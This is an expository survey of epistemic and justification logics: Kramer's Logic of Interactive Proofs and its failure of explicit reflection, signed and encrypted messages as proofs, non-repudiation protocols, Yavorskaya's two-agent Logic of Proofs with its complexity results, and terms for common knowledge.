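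Everything that LiP derives is true in all of its models, so LiP does not derive explicit reflection. Kramer also argues for the converse, that LiP derives every formula that is true in all models, but one step of his argument is invalid as written. He has to show that every state in a certain constructed model has an accessible state. He supposes that M :_a φ is true in a state and φ is false there, then derives a contradiction by applying a rule for theorems to an implication that holds in that state but need not be a theorem. If this step were valid, it would establish explicit reflection. The usual argument can replace it. The statements that M proves to a in a given state are jointly consistent, since otherwise M would prove a contradiction to a, so some state of the constructed model makes them all true.

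We can see what would follow from adding explicit reflection to LiP as an axiom by deriving the counterexample inside the system. Let ⊤ be any tautology, and let b be its own reviewer.

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n :_b ⊤ | ⊤ is a theorem, so any message proves it |
| 2 | {n}_b :_b (b k n ∧ n :_b ⊤) | step 1 and peer review |
| 3 | {n}_b :_b (b k n) | step 2 and distribution |
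| 4 | b k n → b k {n}_b | b can sign what it has |
| 5 | n :_b (b k n) | steps 3 and 4 and the third rule |
| 6 | b k n | step 5 and explicit reflection |

The first five steps are valid in LiP. With the sixth, the system proves that b has n, and by the same reasoning that every agent has every message. The system is still consistent, because all the axioms, including explicit reflection, hold if one counts every formula a k M as true and reads M :_a φ simply as φ. But no agent then has a message that another lacks, and Kramer asks why such agents would communicate at all.

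Although explicit reflection fails, every message proves it to the agent concerned. For every φ,

M :_a ((M :_a φ) → φ)

is a theorem of LiP, because a has M in all the accessible states and conditional reflection applies there. Before b receives n, it can therefore know that once it has n, whatever n proves to it will be true. The formula has the same shape as □(□F → F), the S4 theorem that clashed with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In a system with Löb's principle, one could pass from it to M :_a φ for every φ, including contradictions. LiP does not have Löb's principle, and its language has no means of forming the self-referential sentence that Löb's proof requires.

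Kramer illustrates conditional reflection with an example from Edmund Gettier. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has reasons for it, but few people would say that he knows it. If "strong evidence" means a message M that Smith has and that proves his premises to him, conditional reflection implies that Jones will get the job. This contradicts the story, because only one of them can get it. Gettier's story depends on misleading evidence, but a proof in Kramer's sense cannot mislead an agent that has it. The contradiction follows only if Smith has M. If he doesn't, M can be a proof for Smith that Jones will get the job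 even though Smith gets it.

### When the agent has every message

Explicit reflection holds again if there is only one agent, a, and no data apart from its name. Every message is then built from the name by pairing and signing, such as (a, {a}_a). Agent a has its own name and can carry out both operations, so a k M is a theorem for every M. The condition in conditional reflection is therefore always satisfied, which leaves (M :_a φ) → φ.

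The result depends less on the number of agents than it seems to. If the language again includes the source's random number n, a single agent a is enough for the counterexample, because n proves to a that a has n even when a has not received it. A society of many agents that shared every message would satisfy explicit reflection. A single reasoner doesn't need the condition that it has the proof, because it has all the proofs. Kramer's one-agent case ensures this by allowing only messages that the agent could have produced itself.

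In any society, the axiom a k a gives (a :_a φ) → φ, so explicit reflection always holds for at least one message, the agent's own name. Kramer considers dropping the axiom, since names have little point when there is only one agent. Without it, nothing guarantees that the agent has any message, and (M :_a φ) → φ is no longer a theorem for any M. He compares the resulting logic to GL, the logic of provability in arithmetic, which also lacks □F → F.

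In the one-agent case reflection holds again, but it no longer matters which proof a formula names, because (M :_a φ) and (M′ :_a φ) are equivalent for all M and M′. An agent that always has every message cannot tell any two states apart, so a message proves φ to it only if φ is true in all states, and in that case every other message proves φ too.

### The Logic of Proofs inside LiP

Kramer formally compares LP and LiP in the one-agent case. His translation turns t:F into the corresponding formula with :_a. It replaces both application s·t and sum s+t with pairing, the proof checker !t with a's signature, and each constant with a's name. Every theorem of LP becomes a theorem of one-agent LiP. The translated axioms for application and sum hold because a pair proves whatever follows from its two parts together. The proof-checker axiom becomes an instance of peer review in which a is its own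 reviewer. The translation of explicit reflection holds because a has every message.

The converse fails, so the translation does not embed LP in LiP. An embedding would turn only theorems into theorems. Consider the formula

t:(F → G) → (t:F → t:G).

LP does not derive t:(F → G) → (t:F → t:G), although the translation of this formula is the distribution axiom of LiP. From t:(F → G) and t:F, LP yields (t·t):G, where the longer term records the extra inference. LiP does not record this inference, because its agents draw all inferences immediately and without help. The translation also gives s·t and s+t the same form, although in arithmetic s·t applies modus ponens and s+t only concatenates the derivations.

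Kramer attributes the failure to an essential difference between the two logics: LP is about truths that hold everywhere, while LiP is about truths that hold only in some states. Another explanation is that in one-agent LiP all messages prove the same statements, so translating an LP formula has much the same effect as replacing every term with □, which turns theorems of LP into theorems of S4. The translation shows that LP's laws hold for an agent that has every proof, but it loses the distinctions between proofs that Artemov introduced terms to express.

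### Changing facts and theorems

The counterexamples so far concern which agents have received which messages. The consistency axiom shows how much further the failure of reflection extends. It corresponds to seriality of the models, which means that every state has at least one accessible state for each message and agent. Delivering the message to the agent produces such a state.

Suppose that φ has the same truth value in all states of a model, and that M :_a φ is true in some state s. By seriality, some state is accessible from s, and φ is true there, so φ is also true in s. Therefore (M :_a φ) → φ holds for every such φ, whether or not a has M. Kramer states only the special case that no message proves a contradiction, but the general result follows directly from his definitions.

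Explicit reflection thus still holds for the theorems of mathematics, provided that the model keeps the truth value of every mathematical statement constant. If φ is "there are infinitely many primes", no message can prove φ to anyone unless φ is true. Arithmetic meets this condition, so the counterexample does not affect the use of explicit reflection there.

A statement can be true in some states and false in others without changing over time. Suppose a committee has voted in secret and its clerk writes a record D only if the motion passed, so that the motion passed in every state where anyone has D. Then D is a proof for b that the motion passed, even if the motion failed and no record exists or ever will. The accessible states agree with the actual state about what b already has but can differ from it about the vote, so they are alternatives to the actual state and need not be its future.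 But if a has D, then the motion passed, because D proves the same thing to every agent. The statement "b has n" was unusual in that a could have a proof of it for b even though it was false.

Explicit reflection holds rather trivially for theorems, because any message proves them to any agent. For example, b's own name is a proof for b of Fermat's last theorem, which b already knows. LiP therefore cannot describe a mathematician who fails to know a theorem because the proof is in someone else's notebook, although this is perhaps the first case that comes to mind on hearing that provability does not imply knowledge.

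Kramer says he could have kept a version of LP's constant rule, under which only particular messages prove the axioms, but he thought it pointless to demand special proofs of truths that no agent needs to be told. For agents with limited resources, he suggests restricting the axioms that let agents pair and sign messages without limit. Those agents could then infer less, but a model of the mathematician would also need a different definition of K_a.

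### Has the colon changed its meaning?

A defender of LP can object that Kramer's counterexample is correct but refutes a different axiom from LP's t:F → F. In arithmetic, t:F means that t codes a derivation of F. In Kramer's logic, M :_a φ means that M would make a know φ if a had M. This is a conditional, and a conditional can be true when both its parts are false, so "if b had n, b would know that b has n" does not imply that b has n.

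Other readings of the notation support the objection. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (2013), on logics for agents with imperfect evidence, reads t:φ as saying that an agent believes φ and that t is its justification. Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer (2021), in a paper also called *A logic of interactive proofs*, study a prover and a verifier who each have their own evidence, and read t :_a A as "agent a knows A for reason t". They can safely keep t :_a A → A as an axiom because what an agent knows is true. On their reading, "b knows, for reason n, that b has n" is false when b lacks n. Reflection therefore does not fail just because agents have different proofs. "Proof" must also be understood in a way that allows a message to be a proof for an agent that does not have it.

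Kramer's sense of "proof" also differs from the ordinary one. When only a has n, b knows that n is a proof for b of "b has n", because this is true in all states. But b also knows that "b has n" is false. In ordinary speech, it would be absurd to say that someone knows there is a proof of a statement and also knows that the statement is false. It would be more natural to call n a potential proof, or to say that n would be conclusive evidence if b received it.

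Kramer made the change knowingly. In *Towards Interactive Belief, Knowledge & Provability* (2007), he called a message a proof of φ if any agent that obtained it would know φ. He called φ provable for an agent b if b has such a message, and he described this notion as "other than Artëmov's". LiP keeps the distinction between a message being a proof and an agent having it, and lets a formula name the particular agent that the message would convince.

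His reason is that he wants to explain proofs by their effect on the agents that receive them. LP takes t:F as basic, whereas Kramer defines M :_a φ through two kinds of knowledge, having M and knowing that φ. His definition also lets us call something a proof before anyone has sent it. Suppose that a wants to convince b that a or b has n, and must choose between sending n and an unrelated number m. If "proof for b" meant b's actual reason for knowing something, neither number would be a proof yet, and the notion would not help a to choose. On Kramer's definition, n is already a proof of the statement for b, and m is not. A logic of communication needs some way to express this difference, whatever we call it.

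The objection is therefore right that LP's axiom is unsound only on Kramer's reading of it. Little else depends on the choice of reading, because one can recover the stronger notion within LiP by putting possession back into the formula. Let "M is b's proof of φ" abbreviate b k M ∧ M :_b φ. Conditional reflection then becomes "if M is b's proof of φ, then φ", which has the form of explicit reflection. The counterparts of LP's axioms for application and the proof checker also hold, since b can pair and sign whatever it has. The counterpart of the sum axiom fails. In LP, s+t proves whatever s proves, for any t. But if M is b's proof of φ, the pair (M, M′) need not be, because b may not have M′.

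## A signed message: communication as the oracle that supplies the proof

In the Logic of Interactive Proofs (LiP), an agent may lack a message, such as a random number or a text signed by another agent. If it cannot build the message from what it has, it can get it only from a peer. Kramer says the peer then acts as an oracle, a term from computability theory for a black box that answers questions a machine cannot settle by computing.

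The oracle in his definitions is mostly imaginary. To decide whether M is a proof for b, we suppose that an oracle has given M to b and ask what b would then know. This question has an answer even if nobody sends anything.

### One more message

Let D_a(s) again be the set of messages that a can build in state s, and let D_a(s + M) be the set that a could build in s if it also had M. A state s′ is s minimally enriched with M, for agent a, when

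D_a(s′) = D_a(s + M).

Kramer writes this as s <_a^M s′. In s′, agent a has M, whatever it can build using M, and nothing else new. If M is the signed message {n}_b, for example, then a also has n and b's name in s′, because it can read them from M. If a already has M in s, then s is its own minimal enrichment.

The equation restricts only what a has. In the model with the single number n, if neither agent starts with n, there are two minimal enrichments with n for b, "only b has n" and "both have n", because the oracle may or may not have given n to a as well.

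We can now restate "M proves φ to a" as a claim about what a would know after one step. M is an instant proof of φ for a in s if a knows φ in every s′ with s <_a^M s′. That is, a would know φ if it received M and learned nothing else. The proofs discussed so far, which Kramer calls persistent, are stronger, since they require a to know φ in every richer state in which it has M, whatever else it has received.

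Kramer shows that every richer state is a minimal enrichment with some single message, because an agent has received only finitely many messages and can join the new ones into one nested pair. So M is a persistent proof of φ exactly when (M, M′) is an instant proof of φ for every message M′.

Kramer compares instant proofs with David Lewis's account of conditionals. On that account, "if A were the case, B would be" is true when B holds in the closest states where A holds. Minimal enrichment picks out the closest states in which a has M. Persistent proofs also depend on states further away, so Lewis's conditional is too weak to define them.

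### Proofs that later messages undo

In *Logic of Non-Monotonic Interactive Proofs*, Kramer (2018) develops a separate logic of instant proofs. One application is access control, where an agent shows a guard a credential to get access to a file. Such credentials are often valid only temporarily, because they work once or because another message can revoke them.

Kramer leaves the details of the access policy open, but a simple policy shows how a message can undo a proof. Let P be a pass and V a notice revoking it. Suppose the holder may write to the file as long as the guard b has P and does not have V. In a state where b has neither, P is an instant proof for b that the holder may write, because on receiving P, b would have P but not V, and would know both facts. The pair (P, V) is not a proof of this, since b would then also have V. P is therefore not a persistent proof.

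Conditional reflection, the principle that what M proves to a is true if a has M, still holds after the revocation. Once V arrives, the holder may no longer write, but P also no longer proves that the holder may. The guard did know that the holder could write, and the fact then changed.

A single law separates the two kinds of proof:

if M proves φ to a, then (M, M′) proves φ to a.

Persistent proofs obey this law, unlike instant proofs. Kramer shows that adding it to the logic of instant proofs gives LiP, apart from notation. Without the law, an agent cannot always combine its proofs. In the example, P is an instant proof that b lacks V, and V is an instant proof that b has V, but no message proves both.

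The policy made the permission depend on what the guard has. Suppose instead that the pass lapses as soon as the office that issued it has V, even if the notice has not reached the guard. Then P is not even an instant proof. In Kramer's models one can always add a delivery to another agent without changing what b has, so b can never rule out that the office has V. For the same reason, no message can prove to b, even for an instant, that another agent still lacks something it could have received.

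Kramer also uses instant proofs to state a privacy requirement. If the owner of a medical database removes some entries before releasing a copy M, then M must not be an instant proof of the sensitive fact φ for the agent who reads it. Requiring only that M not be a persistent proof would be weaker, because M could still reveal φ at the moment of reading.

### What a signature adds

In the state where only a has n, the source could send n to b. Then b would know that a or b has n, but not that a has it. If a instead sends {n}_a, which is n signed by a, b also learns that a has n.

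Only a can produce a's signature, so in every state in which b has {n}_a, a has it too. The axiom that lets agents read signed messages, which Kramer calls signature analysis, then implies that a has n. Since this holds in all the states that b cannot tell from the actual one, b knows that a has n, regardless of who delivers the message or whether a meant b to see it.

Peer review, the LiP axiom about signed proofs, extends this from having a message to having a proof. Kramer shows that if M proves φ to a, then {M}_a proves to each reviewer that a knows φ. He therefore calls signed messages "proofs of knowledge."

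Agent a's signature on M proves only that a has M. If M proves nothing of interest to a, signing it does not make it a proof of anything else.

### The contract

LiP excludes Edmund Gettier's story of Smith and Jones if "strong evidence" means a proof that Smith possesses. Kramer describes what such a proof might consist of. The personnel department, HR, signs a contract W giving Jones the job, and Smith receives the signed contract {W}_HR. Smith also has a message E that proves to him that Jones has ten coins in his pocket.

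The example assumes that W proves to HR that Jones has the job, with the group G of HR, Smith and Jones as reviewers. This would hold if, for instance, HR had W only in states where it had given Jones the job, and everyone took this for granted. Below, job(Jones) means Jones has the job, and coins(Jones) means he has ten coins in his pocket.

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HR k W → HR k {W}_HR | HR can sign what it has (signature synthesis) |
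| 2 | Smith k {W}_HR | the signed contract reaches Smith |
| 3 | W :_HR^G job(Jones) | assumption about the contract |
| 4 | {W}_HR :_Smith^G (HR k W ∧ W :_HR^G job(Jones)) | step 3 and peer review |
| 5 | {W}_HR :_Smith^G job(Jones) | step 4, conditional reflection and distribution |
| 6 | {W}_HR :_Smith job(Jones) | step 5 and group decomposition |
| 7 | Smith k E ∧ E :_Smith coins(Jones) | assumption about the coins |
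| 8 | Smith k (E, {W}_HR) | steps 2 and 7 and pairing |
| 9 | (E, {W}_HR) :_Smith (job(Jones) ∧ coins(Jones)) | steps 6 and 7, since a pair proves what its parts prove |
| 10 | job(Jones) ∧ coins(Jones) | steps 8 and 9 and conditional reflection |

Step 1 explains how the signed contract comes to exist, and Kramer's own derivation begins at step 2. Step 4 depends on signature analysis, as just described. Since Smith has {W}_HR, HR must have it too, and HR can read W from it.

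The derivation uses conditional reflection twice. Step 5 applies it to HR. It is a theorem of LiP that if HR has W, and W proves to HR that Jones has the job, then Jones has the job. Every message proves every theorem, so {W}_HR proves this one to Smith, and distribution yields the conclusion. Step 10 applies conditional reflection to Smith, who has the pair and can therefore rely on what it proves.

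The last line means only that Jones has the job and the coins. Smith knows this by the definition of a proof, because he has the pair.

Smith needs the signature. If someone leaks him an unsigned copy of W, Smith might have W while HR does not and Jones has no job. Step 3 does not rule this out, because it concerns only what W would prove to HR. W alone is therefore not a proof for Smith.

The third step also assumes a lot, because the proof has to be persistent. If HR can withdraw the offer, W cannot be a persistent proof that Jones has the job. W is not an instant proof for Smith either, since HR might have withdrawn the offer without Smith hearing about it. But W could be a persistent proof that HR offered Jones the job at some point, because later events cannot make that false.

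### The contract in an envelope

Kramer gives two axioms for encryption but no example like the following one. Let [M]_Z be the message M encrypted with the key Z.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| a k (M, Z) → a k [M]_Z | An agent that has a message and a key can encrypt the message. |
| a k ([M]_Z, Z) → a k M | An agent that has a ciphertext and its key can decrypt it. |

From the second axiom, Kramer derives that if M proves φ to a, then the pair ([M]_Z, Z) does so too.

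Suppose HR encrypts the signed contract and sends Smith the ciphertext X = [{W}_HR]_Z without the key Z. Smith has X but not {W}_HR, so the derivation above cannot start. When Z arrives, he decrypts X to get {W}_HR and then knows that Jones has the job.

Even before Smith receives the key Z, it is a proof for him that Jones has the job, because he already has the ciphertext X and needs only Z to read the contract. Z need not be a proof for Jones, who has no ciphertext to decrypt with it. The pair (X, Z) is a proof for both. An ordinary random number can therefore serve as a proof of a contract, depending on what its recipient already has.

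X alone is not a proof because the models ban forged signatures only where some agent can extract the signature from its messages. Smith cannot extract HR's signature from X, so in some state he has X although HR has signed nothing, and in that state Jones may not have the job. If we required every ciphertext to come from someone who had its content, X alone would prove to Smith that HR had signed W, and he would know who had the job without being able to read the contract.

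This odd result arises because Kramer's agents tell states apart by exactly which messages they have, so Smith always distinguishes X from an encrypted shopping list. In practice, the two look alike to anyone without the key. A more realistic model would treat two states as indistinguishable to Smith if they differed only in the contents of ciphertexts he cannot open.

### Knowing that M is a proof, and having it

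Kramer proves that reviewers have the common knowledge the superscript is meant to express. Step 3 of the contract derivation therefore implies that HR, Smith and Jones have common knowledge that W would prove to HR that Jones has the job, even if only HR has W.

The argument uses only the definition of a reviewed proof, which covers every state reachable from the actual state s by steps to richer states. If a reviewer c cannot tell s from s′, then c has the same messages in both, so s′ counts as richer than s for c. Every state reachable from s′ is therefore reachable from s, so M is a proof in s′ too. Repeating the argument shows that M is a proof in every state of any chain where each state is indistinguishable from the one before it to some member of the group, which is what common knowledge requires.

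Since c has the same messages in both states, the argument also works in the other direction, so if M is not a proof, the group has common knowledge of that too. Kramer compares this with Karl Popper's demand that it be possible to discover that a false hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that M is a proof.

This common knowledge comes from what everyone already knows about contracts, not from M, which may still be in HR's drawer. Kramer notes that a group may have to establish common knowledge by other means before it starts to communicate, because some channels cannot create it, as in the coordinated attack problem.

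Knowing what M would prove is also different from knowing that someone has M. In the original example, a has n and so has a proof of S, "a or b has n". If b could prove that a has a proof of S, b would know that S is true. But b does not know S, so b cannot prove from what b has that a has a proof of S.

Now let a send {n}_a. If b is a reviewer, peer review implies that {n}_a proves to b that a has n and that n proves S to a. Once {n}_a arrives, b has a proof that a has a proof of S. Kramer points out that "if a has a proof of φ, then b has a proof that a has one" therefore cannot be a law, even when b belongs to the reviewing community.

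Signature analysis also lets b read n from the signed message, so a has convinced b that it has a proof by revealing the proof to b.

### What the oracle picture takes for granted

Peer review would be unsound if agents could forge signatures, because Smith could then have {W}_HR even though HR had never seen W, and the signed contract would prove nothing about the job. Kramer treats unforgeability as a property of the communication setting. Among agents who trust each other, writing the sender's name on the message is enough, and when people talk face to face, the listener can see who is speaking. On the open internet, public-key cryptography can make signatures practically impossible to forge, whereas his models rule out forgery entirely.

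In this picture, what each message would prove is also fixed in advance. Whoever builds the model decides in which states HR has W and in which states Jones has the job, and this determines what W would prove to whom. Smith and the other reviewers already have common knowledge that the contract is good evidence, so Smith does not have to judge this when he receives it.

Suppose HR sometimes signs contracts as a bluff. Then there is a state in which HR has W and Jones does not have the job, so W does not prove to HR that Jones has it. Step 3 fails, although every signature is genuine. LiP has no fallback, such as a lower degree of confidence for Smith, because its proofs produce either knowledge or nothing. Kramer leaves belief, including false belief, to two other logics, the Logic of Evidence and the Logic of Deception. A prover who may cheat does not fit the oracle picture, because whatever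 an oracle supplies is correct by definition.

### Evidence for a judge

Signed messages often matter most in a later dispute, when a sender denies having sent a message or a recipient denies having received it. A non-repudiation protocol gives each side evidence to show a judge. Studer's 2011 paper *An application of justification logic to protocol verification* analysed one such protocol with named evidence terms like those of the Logic of Proofs (LP).

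Jianying Zhou and Dieter Gollmann designed the protocol. A wants to send a message M to B with the help of a trusted third party T. A first encrypts M with a key Z. The ciphertext C is called the commitment because A sends it before B can read it. After the five steps of Studer's simplified version, the parties hold the following evidence.

| Step | What happens | B's evidence of origin | A's evidence of receipt |
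|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends B the signed commitment C. | A said C. | none |
| 2 | B sends A a signed receipt R. | A said C. | B has C. |
| 3 | A sends Z to T, who signs and publishes it. | A said C. | B has C. |
| 4 | B gets Z from T and decrypts C. | A said C and Z, and so M. | B has C. |
| 5 | A checks that Z is available from T. | A said M. | B has C and can get Z, and so M. |

The steps are ordered so that neither side is meant to gain by stopping early. If B stops after the first step, it has a ciphertext it cannot read. If A stops after the second, its receipt covers only the commitment. Once T has published the key, each side can complete its evidence without the other's help. T supplies what B could not have produced itself, as the oracle does in the encrypted-contract example.

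To prove that A sent M, B shows the judge A's signed commitment, and T provides the signed key. Studer's logic has an application operation, s·t, as in LP. It also has a checker, !t, for the evidence one agent gets by checking another's signature. Let s_C and s_Z be the two signed messages. The judge reasons as follows.

| Step | The judge believes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A said C. | !s_C, from checking A's signature |
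| 2 | T said Z. | !s_Z, from checking T's signature |
| 3 | A said Z. | t·!s_Z, where t justifies the rule that T publishes only keys it got from A |
| 4 | A said C and Z. | v, built from the evidence in steps 1 and 3 |
| 5 | A said M. | r·v, where r justifies the rule that whoever says C and Z says M |

The argument for receipt has the same form, but it starts from B's signed receipt and uses two other rules of the protocol: B signs a receipt only after getting the commitment, and B will see any key that T publishes. The second rule holds only if the connection to T is not permanently broken. B has signed nothing to confirm that it fetched the key, so A's evidence of receipt rests partly on a prediction about the network.

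The terms record which signatures the judge checked. In Studer's second derivation of step 3, the judge checks A's signature on the key instead of T's, which yields a different term. An earlier proposal by Yasuyuki Tsukada and colleagues expressed non-repudiation of origin without terms, as "if A says M, then the judge knows that A says M". This formula omits B, who has to keep the signed commitment and bring it to court.

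Studer's logic has no reflection axiom, so the judge ends up with a justified belief rather than knowledge. The judge's evidence that A said M does not imply that A said M. The signed messages and the rules of the protocol together do imply it, but only if those rules describe what the parties actually do. Kramer's conditional reflection would let us infer truth from a proof that the judge has, but the messages would count as proofs only if the rules already held in every state of the model.

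Known attacks on protocols of this kind exploit such assumptions. In Studer's formalisation, nothing connects the receipt R with a particular commitment C. If the real protocol does not connect them either, A can get a receipt for one message and present it as the receipt for another. The judge would check a genuine signature, reason correctly, and conclude that B had received a message it never got. Zhou and Gollmann's full protocol links its messages with labels, which Studer leaves out because he considers only a single run.

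Studer identifies two more hidden assumptions in his logic. The first is that every statement an agent makes carries that agent's signature, so the second derivation of step 3 would still be valid if T had removed A's signature from the key before publishing it. The second is that any agent can check any signature, although in practice this requires the signer's public key. LiP shares the second assumption, because signature analysis lets every agent read the signer's name from any signed message it has.

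## Two agents with separate proofs: logics that keep the reflection axiom

Studer gives his judge named evidence but no reflection axiom, and in the Logic of Interactive Proofs (LiP) reflection applies only to proofs that the agent has. Having several agents does not require either restriction. Before Kramer published LiP, Tatiana Yavorskaya gave two agents separate proofs and kept t:F → F as an axiom for both.

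### Two copies of the Logic of Proofs

Earlier logics of evidence for several agents used one system of proofs for the whole group. Yavorskaya (2006), in *Multi-agent Explicit Knowledge*, gave each of two agents a separate system. In her basic logic, LP², each agent has its own variables, its own constants and its own copy of the three operations of the Logic of Proofs (LP). The formula t:_i F means that t is agent i's proof of F, where i is 1 or 2. The axioms are those of LP with this subscript added. Explicit reflection becomes t:_i F → F, and application becomes s:_i (F → G) → (t:_i F → (s·t):_i G).

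LP lets us combine Alice's proof of F → G with Bob's proof of F, although neither agent has both proofs. LP² does not, because its application operation combines only terms that belong to the same agent.

In *Interacting Explicit Evidence Systems*, Yavorskaya (2008) proved these logics complete for both arithmetical and more abstract models. Bucheli, Kuznets and Studer (2011), in *Justifications for Common Knowledge*, suggest thinking of the agents as proof systems for arithmetic that encode derivations differently. A number that codes a derivation of F for agent 1 may then code nothing for agent 2. A finite calculation still determines what a number codes under either encoding, so arithmetic can derive explicit reflection for each agent separately.

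### Why the axiom stays sound

Bucheli and colleagues use models like Fitting's for LP, but give each agent its own evidence function and its own relation for the states it considers possible. For t:_i F to be true, t must be possible evidence for F for agent i, and F must be true in every state that agent i considers possible. These states always include the actual one, so explicit reflection holds for the same reason as in LP. The argument involves only one agent at a time, so it works however much the agents' evidence differs.

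A model with two states shows that agent 1 having a proof of P does not imply that agent 2 has one. Let P be true in u and false in v. In u, agent 1 considers only u possible, while agent 2 considers both states possible. Let every term be possible evidence for every formula, so that agent 2 does not lack evidence for P. Then x:_1 P is true in u for any term x of agent 1, but s:_2 P is false in u for every term s, because agent 2 cannot rule out v. So no formula of the form x:_1 P → s:_2 P is a theorem of LP², although x:_1 P → P is an axiom.

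Agent 2 can also lack a proof of P when there is only one state and P is true in it, because none of agent 2's terms is evidence for P. LP² can thus represent an agent's ignorance of P either by including a state the agent considers possible where P is false, or by giving the agent no evidence for P.

The reflection axiom lets anyone reasoning about the model infer P from x:_1 P. Agent 2 could make the same inference if it had a proof of x:_1 P, because the constant rule gives it a proof of the axiom x:_1 P → P. But agent 2 lacks the information that x is agent 1's proof of P.

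### Verification and conversion

Yavorskaya considers two ways to supply what agent 2 lacks. Each adds an operation that takes a term of agent 1 and produces a term for agent 2. In the table, !′ is agent 2's checker for agent 1's proofs.

| Bridge | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | t:_1 F → !′t:_2 (t:_1 F) | If t is agent 1's proof of F, agent 2 has a proof that it is. |
| Conversion | t:_1 F → ↑t:_2 F | Agent 2 can turn agent 1's proof of F into its own. |

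Verification is enough for agent 2 to obtain a proof of F. Let c be agent 2's constant for the reflection axiom.

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t:_1 F → !′t:_2 (t:_1 F) | verification |
| 2 | c:_2 (t:_1 F → F) | constant rule |
| 3 | t:_1 F → (c·!′t):_2 F | steps 1 and 2 and application |

The second step requires reflection. If agent 1 could have reasons for false statements, agent 2 would learn only that agent 1 has a reason for F.

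Conversion solves Alice and Bob's problem. If Alice, agent 1, has a proof s of F → G, and Bob, agent 2, has a proof t of F, then Bob can convert s to ↑s and apply it to t, which gives (↑s·t):_2 G. Conversion also yields a form of verification. If t is agent 1's proof of F, then !t is agent 1's proof of t:_1 F, and ↑!t is agent 2's proof of the same formula. For agents who have all the axioms of LP, conversion and verification therefore each provide what the other does, but with a different term.

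If agent 2 has the reflection axiom and can convert all of agent 1's proofs into its own, then agent 1's proofs also guarantee truth, even if agent 1 lacks the axiom. From t:_1 F, conversion gives ↑t:_2 F, and reflection for agent 2 then gives F.

In every state of a model, conversion requires agent 1 to consider possible every state that agent 2 considers possible, so agent 2 must be at least as well informed as agent 1. In the example of the random number n, conversion from a to b would make b know that a or b has n as soon as a knows it, even if the source sends nothing to b. Bucheli and colleagues mention a case where this is reasonable. In Artemov's study, an Observer has enough evidence to reproduce another agent's thinking, but that agent doesn't have enough to reproduce the Observer's.

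### What the bridges cost

*Complexity Jumps In Multiagent Justification Logic Under Interacting Justifications* (Achilleos 2014) extends Yavorskaya's logics to any number of agents. In these logics, an agent may have reflection, only consistency (the weaker axiom t:_i ⊥ → ⊥, which rules out reasons for a contradiction), or neither. The logics can include verification and conversion for any pair of agents, and an agent's ordinary proof checker counts as verification of its own proofs.

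The results below concern how hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning true in some state of some model. A formula is a theorem exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so this also determines how hard it is to recognise theorems. They assume that every axiom has a constant and that a constant which proves one instance of an axiom scheme proves every instance.

| Logic | Complexity of satisfiability |
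|---|---|
| LP, with one agent | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Two agents with reflection, with or without bridges | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Certain logics of two agents, one with consistency but not reflection | PSPACE-complete |
| Three agents, where agents 1 and 2 have only consistency and can convert agent 3's proofs | PSPACE-complete |
| The same three agents, if agent 3 also has a proof checker | EXP-complete |

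Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in polynomial time with an oracle for NP. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXP contains those that can be solved in exponential time. The two-agent cases that are PSPACE-complete have conversion in only one direction and at least one verification axiom.

Adding bridges to Yavorskaya's logics therefore does not move them to a higher complexity class. Such increases occur only in logics where some agent lacks reflection. Her logics need only single-state models, because an agent with reflection can consider the actual state possible. An agent with only consistency must also consider some state possible, but this may have to be a different state from the actual one, and in that state the agent needs yet another. In some of the two-agent logics, this can produce a chain of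 exponential length. With three agents, the search for a model can also branch, because agents 1 and 2 may need different states.

Achilleos also showed that every logic in the family is at most NEXP, the nondeterministic counterpart of EXP. Achilleos (2015), in *NEXP-completeness and Universal Hardness Results for Justification Logic*, then found a NEXP-complete logic in the family. Assuming EXP and NEXP differ, it is the first justification logic known to be harder than the modal logic obtained by replacing its terms with boxes. Single-agent justification logics are usually easier than their modal counterparts. For example, LP is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while its counterpart S4 is PSPACE-complete.

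Checking whether a given term t proves a formula for an agent is easier, and is in NP for every logic in the family, because the term already records most of the derivation. A sum r+s doesn't show which of its two parts is the proof, so that must be guessed. If t contains no sums and each constant proves at most one axiom scheme, nothing has to be guessed and the check takes polynomial time.

### Terms for common knowledge

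Neither bridge directly covers common knowledge, which agents often need in order to act together. Bucheli and colleagues add two kinds of term to the agents' own. t:_E A means that t is evidence of mutual knowledge of A, where every agent has a proof of A, and t:_C A means that t is evidence of common knowledge of A. The new axioms for two agents are as follows.

| Name | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
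| Tupling | s:_1 A ∧ t:_2 A → ⟨s, t⟩:_E A | The agents' proofs together form a mutual proof. |
| Projection | t:_E A → π_i t:_i A | Each agent can extract its own proof from a mutual proof. |
| Co-closure, first part | t:_C A → ccl₁(t):_E A | If A is common knowledge, everyone has a proof of A. |
| Co-closure, second part | t:_C A → ccl₂(t):_E (t:_C A) | If A is common knowledge, everyone has a proof that it is. |
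| Induction | A ∧ t:_C (A → s:_E A) → ind(t, s):_C A | If A is true, and it is common knowledge that A brings mutual knowledge of A, then A is common knowledge. |

A term for common knowledge is a finite description of an infinite list of proofs. The operation ccl₁ takes the first item, a mutual proof of A, and ccl₂ gives access to the rest. The term ind(t, s) describes the whole list at once.

Common knowledge needs no separate reflection axiom. If t:_C A is true, then everyone has a proof of A by the first part of co-closure. Projection extracts agent 1's proof, and agent 1's reflection axiom yields A. Bucheli and colleagues prove that the additions produce no new theorems in the language of LP², apart from adjustments to which formulas count as axioms.

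### Coordinated attack

Two generals, G and H, are camped apart and can defeat their enemy only if they attack at the same time. G sends H a message m₁ with the time of the attack, but messages can get lost. Let del mean that m₁ has arrived, and let att mean that the generals attack.

Two assumptions make common knowledge of del necessary for an attack. It is common knowledge that the generals attack only if both know that they do, and that they attack only if m₁ has arrived. Terms t, s and r express this:

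t:_C (att → s:_E att) and r:_C (att → del).

By the induction axiom, att → ind(t, s):_C att. Application then gives

att → (r·ind(t, s)):_C del.

If no term makes del common knowledge, the generals therefore do not attack.

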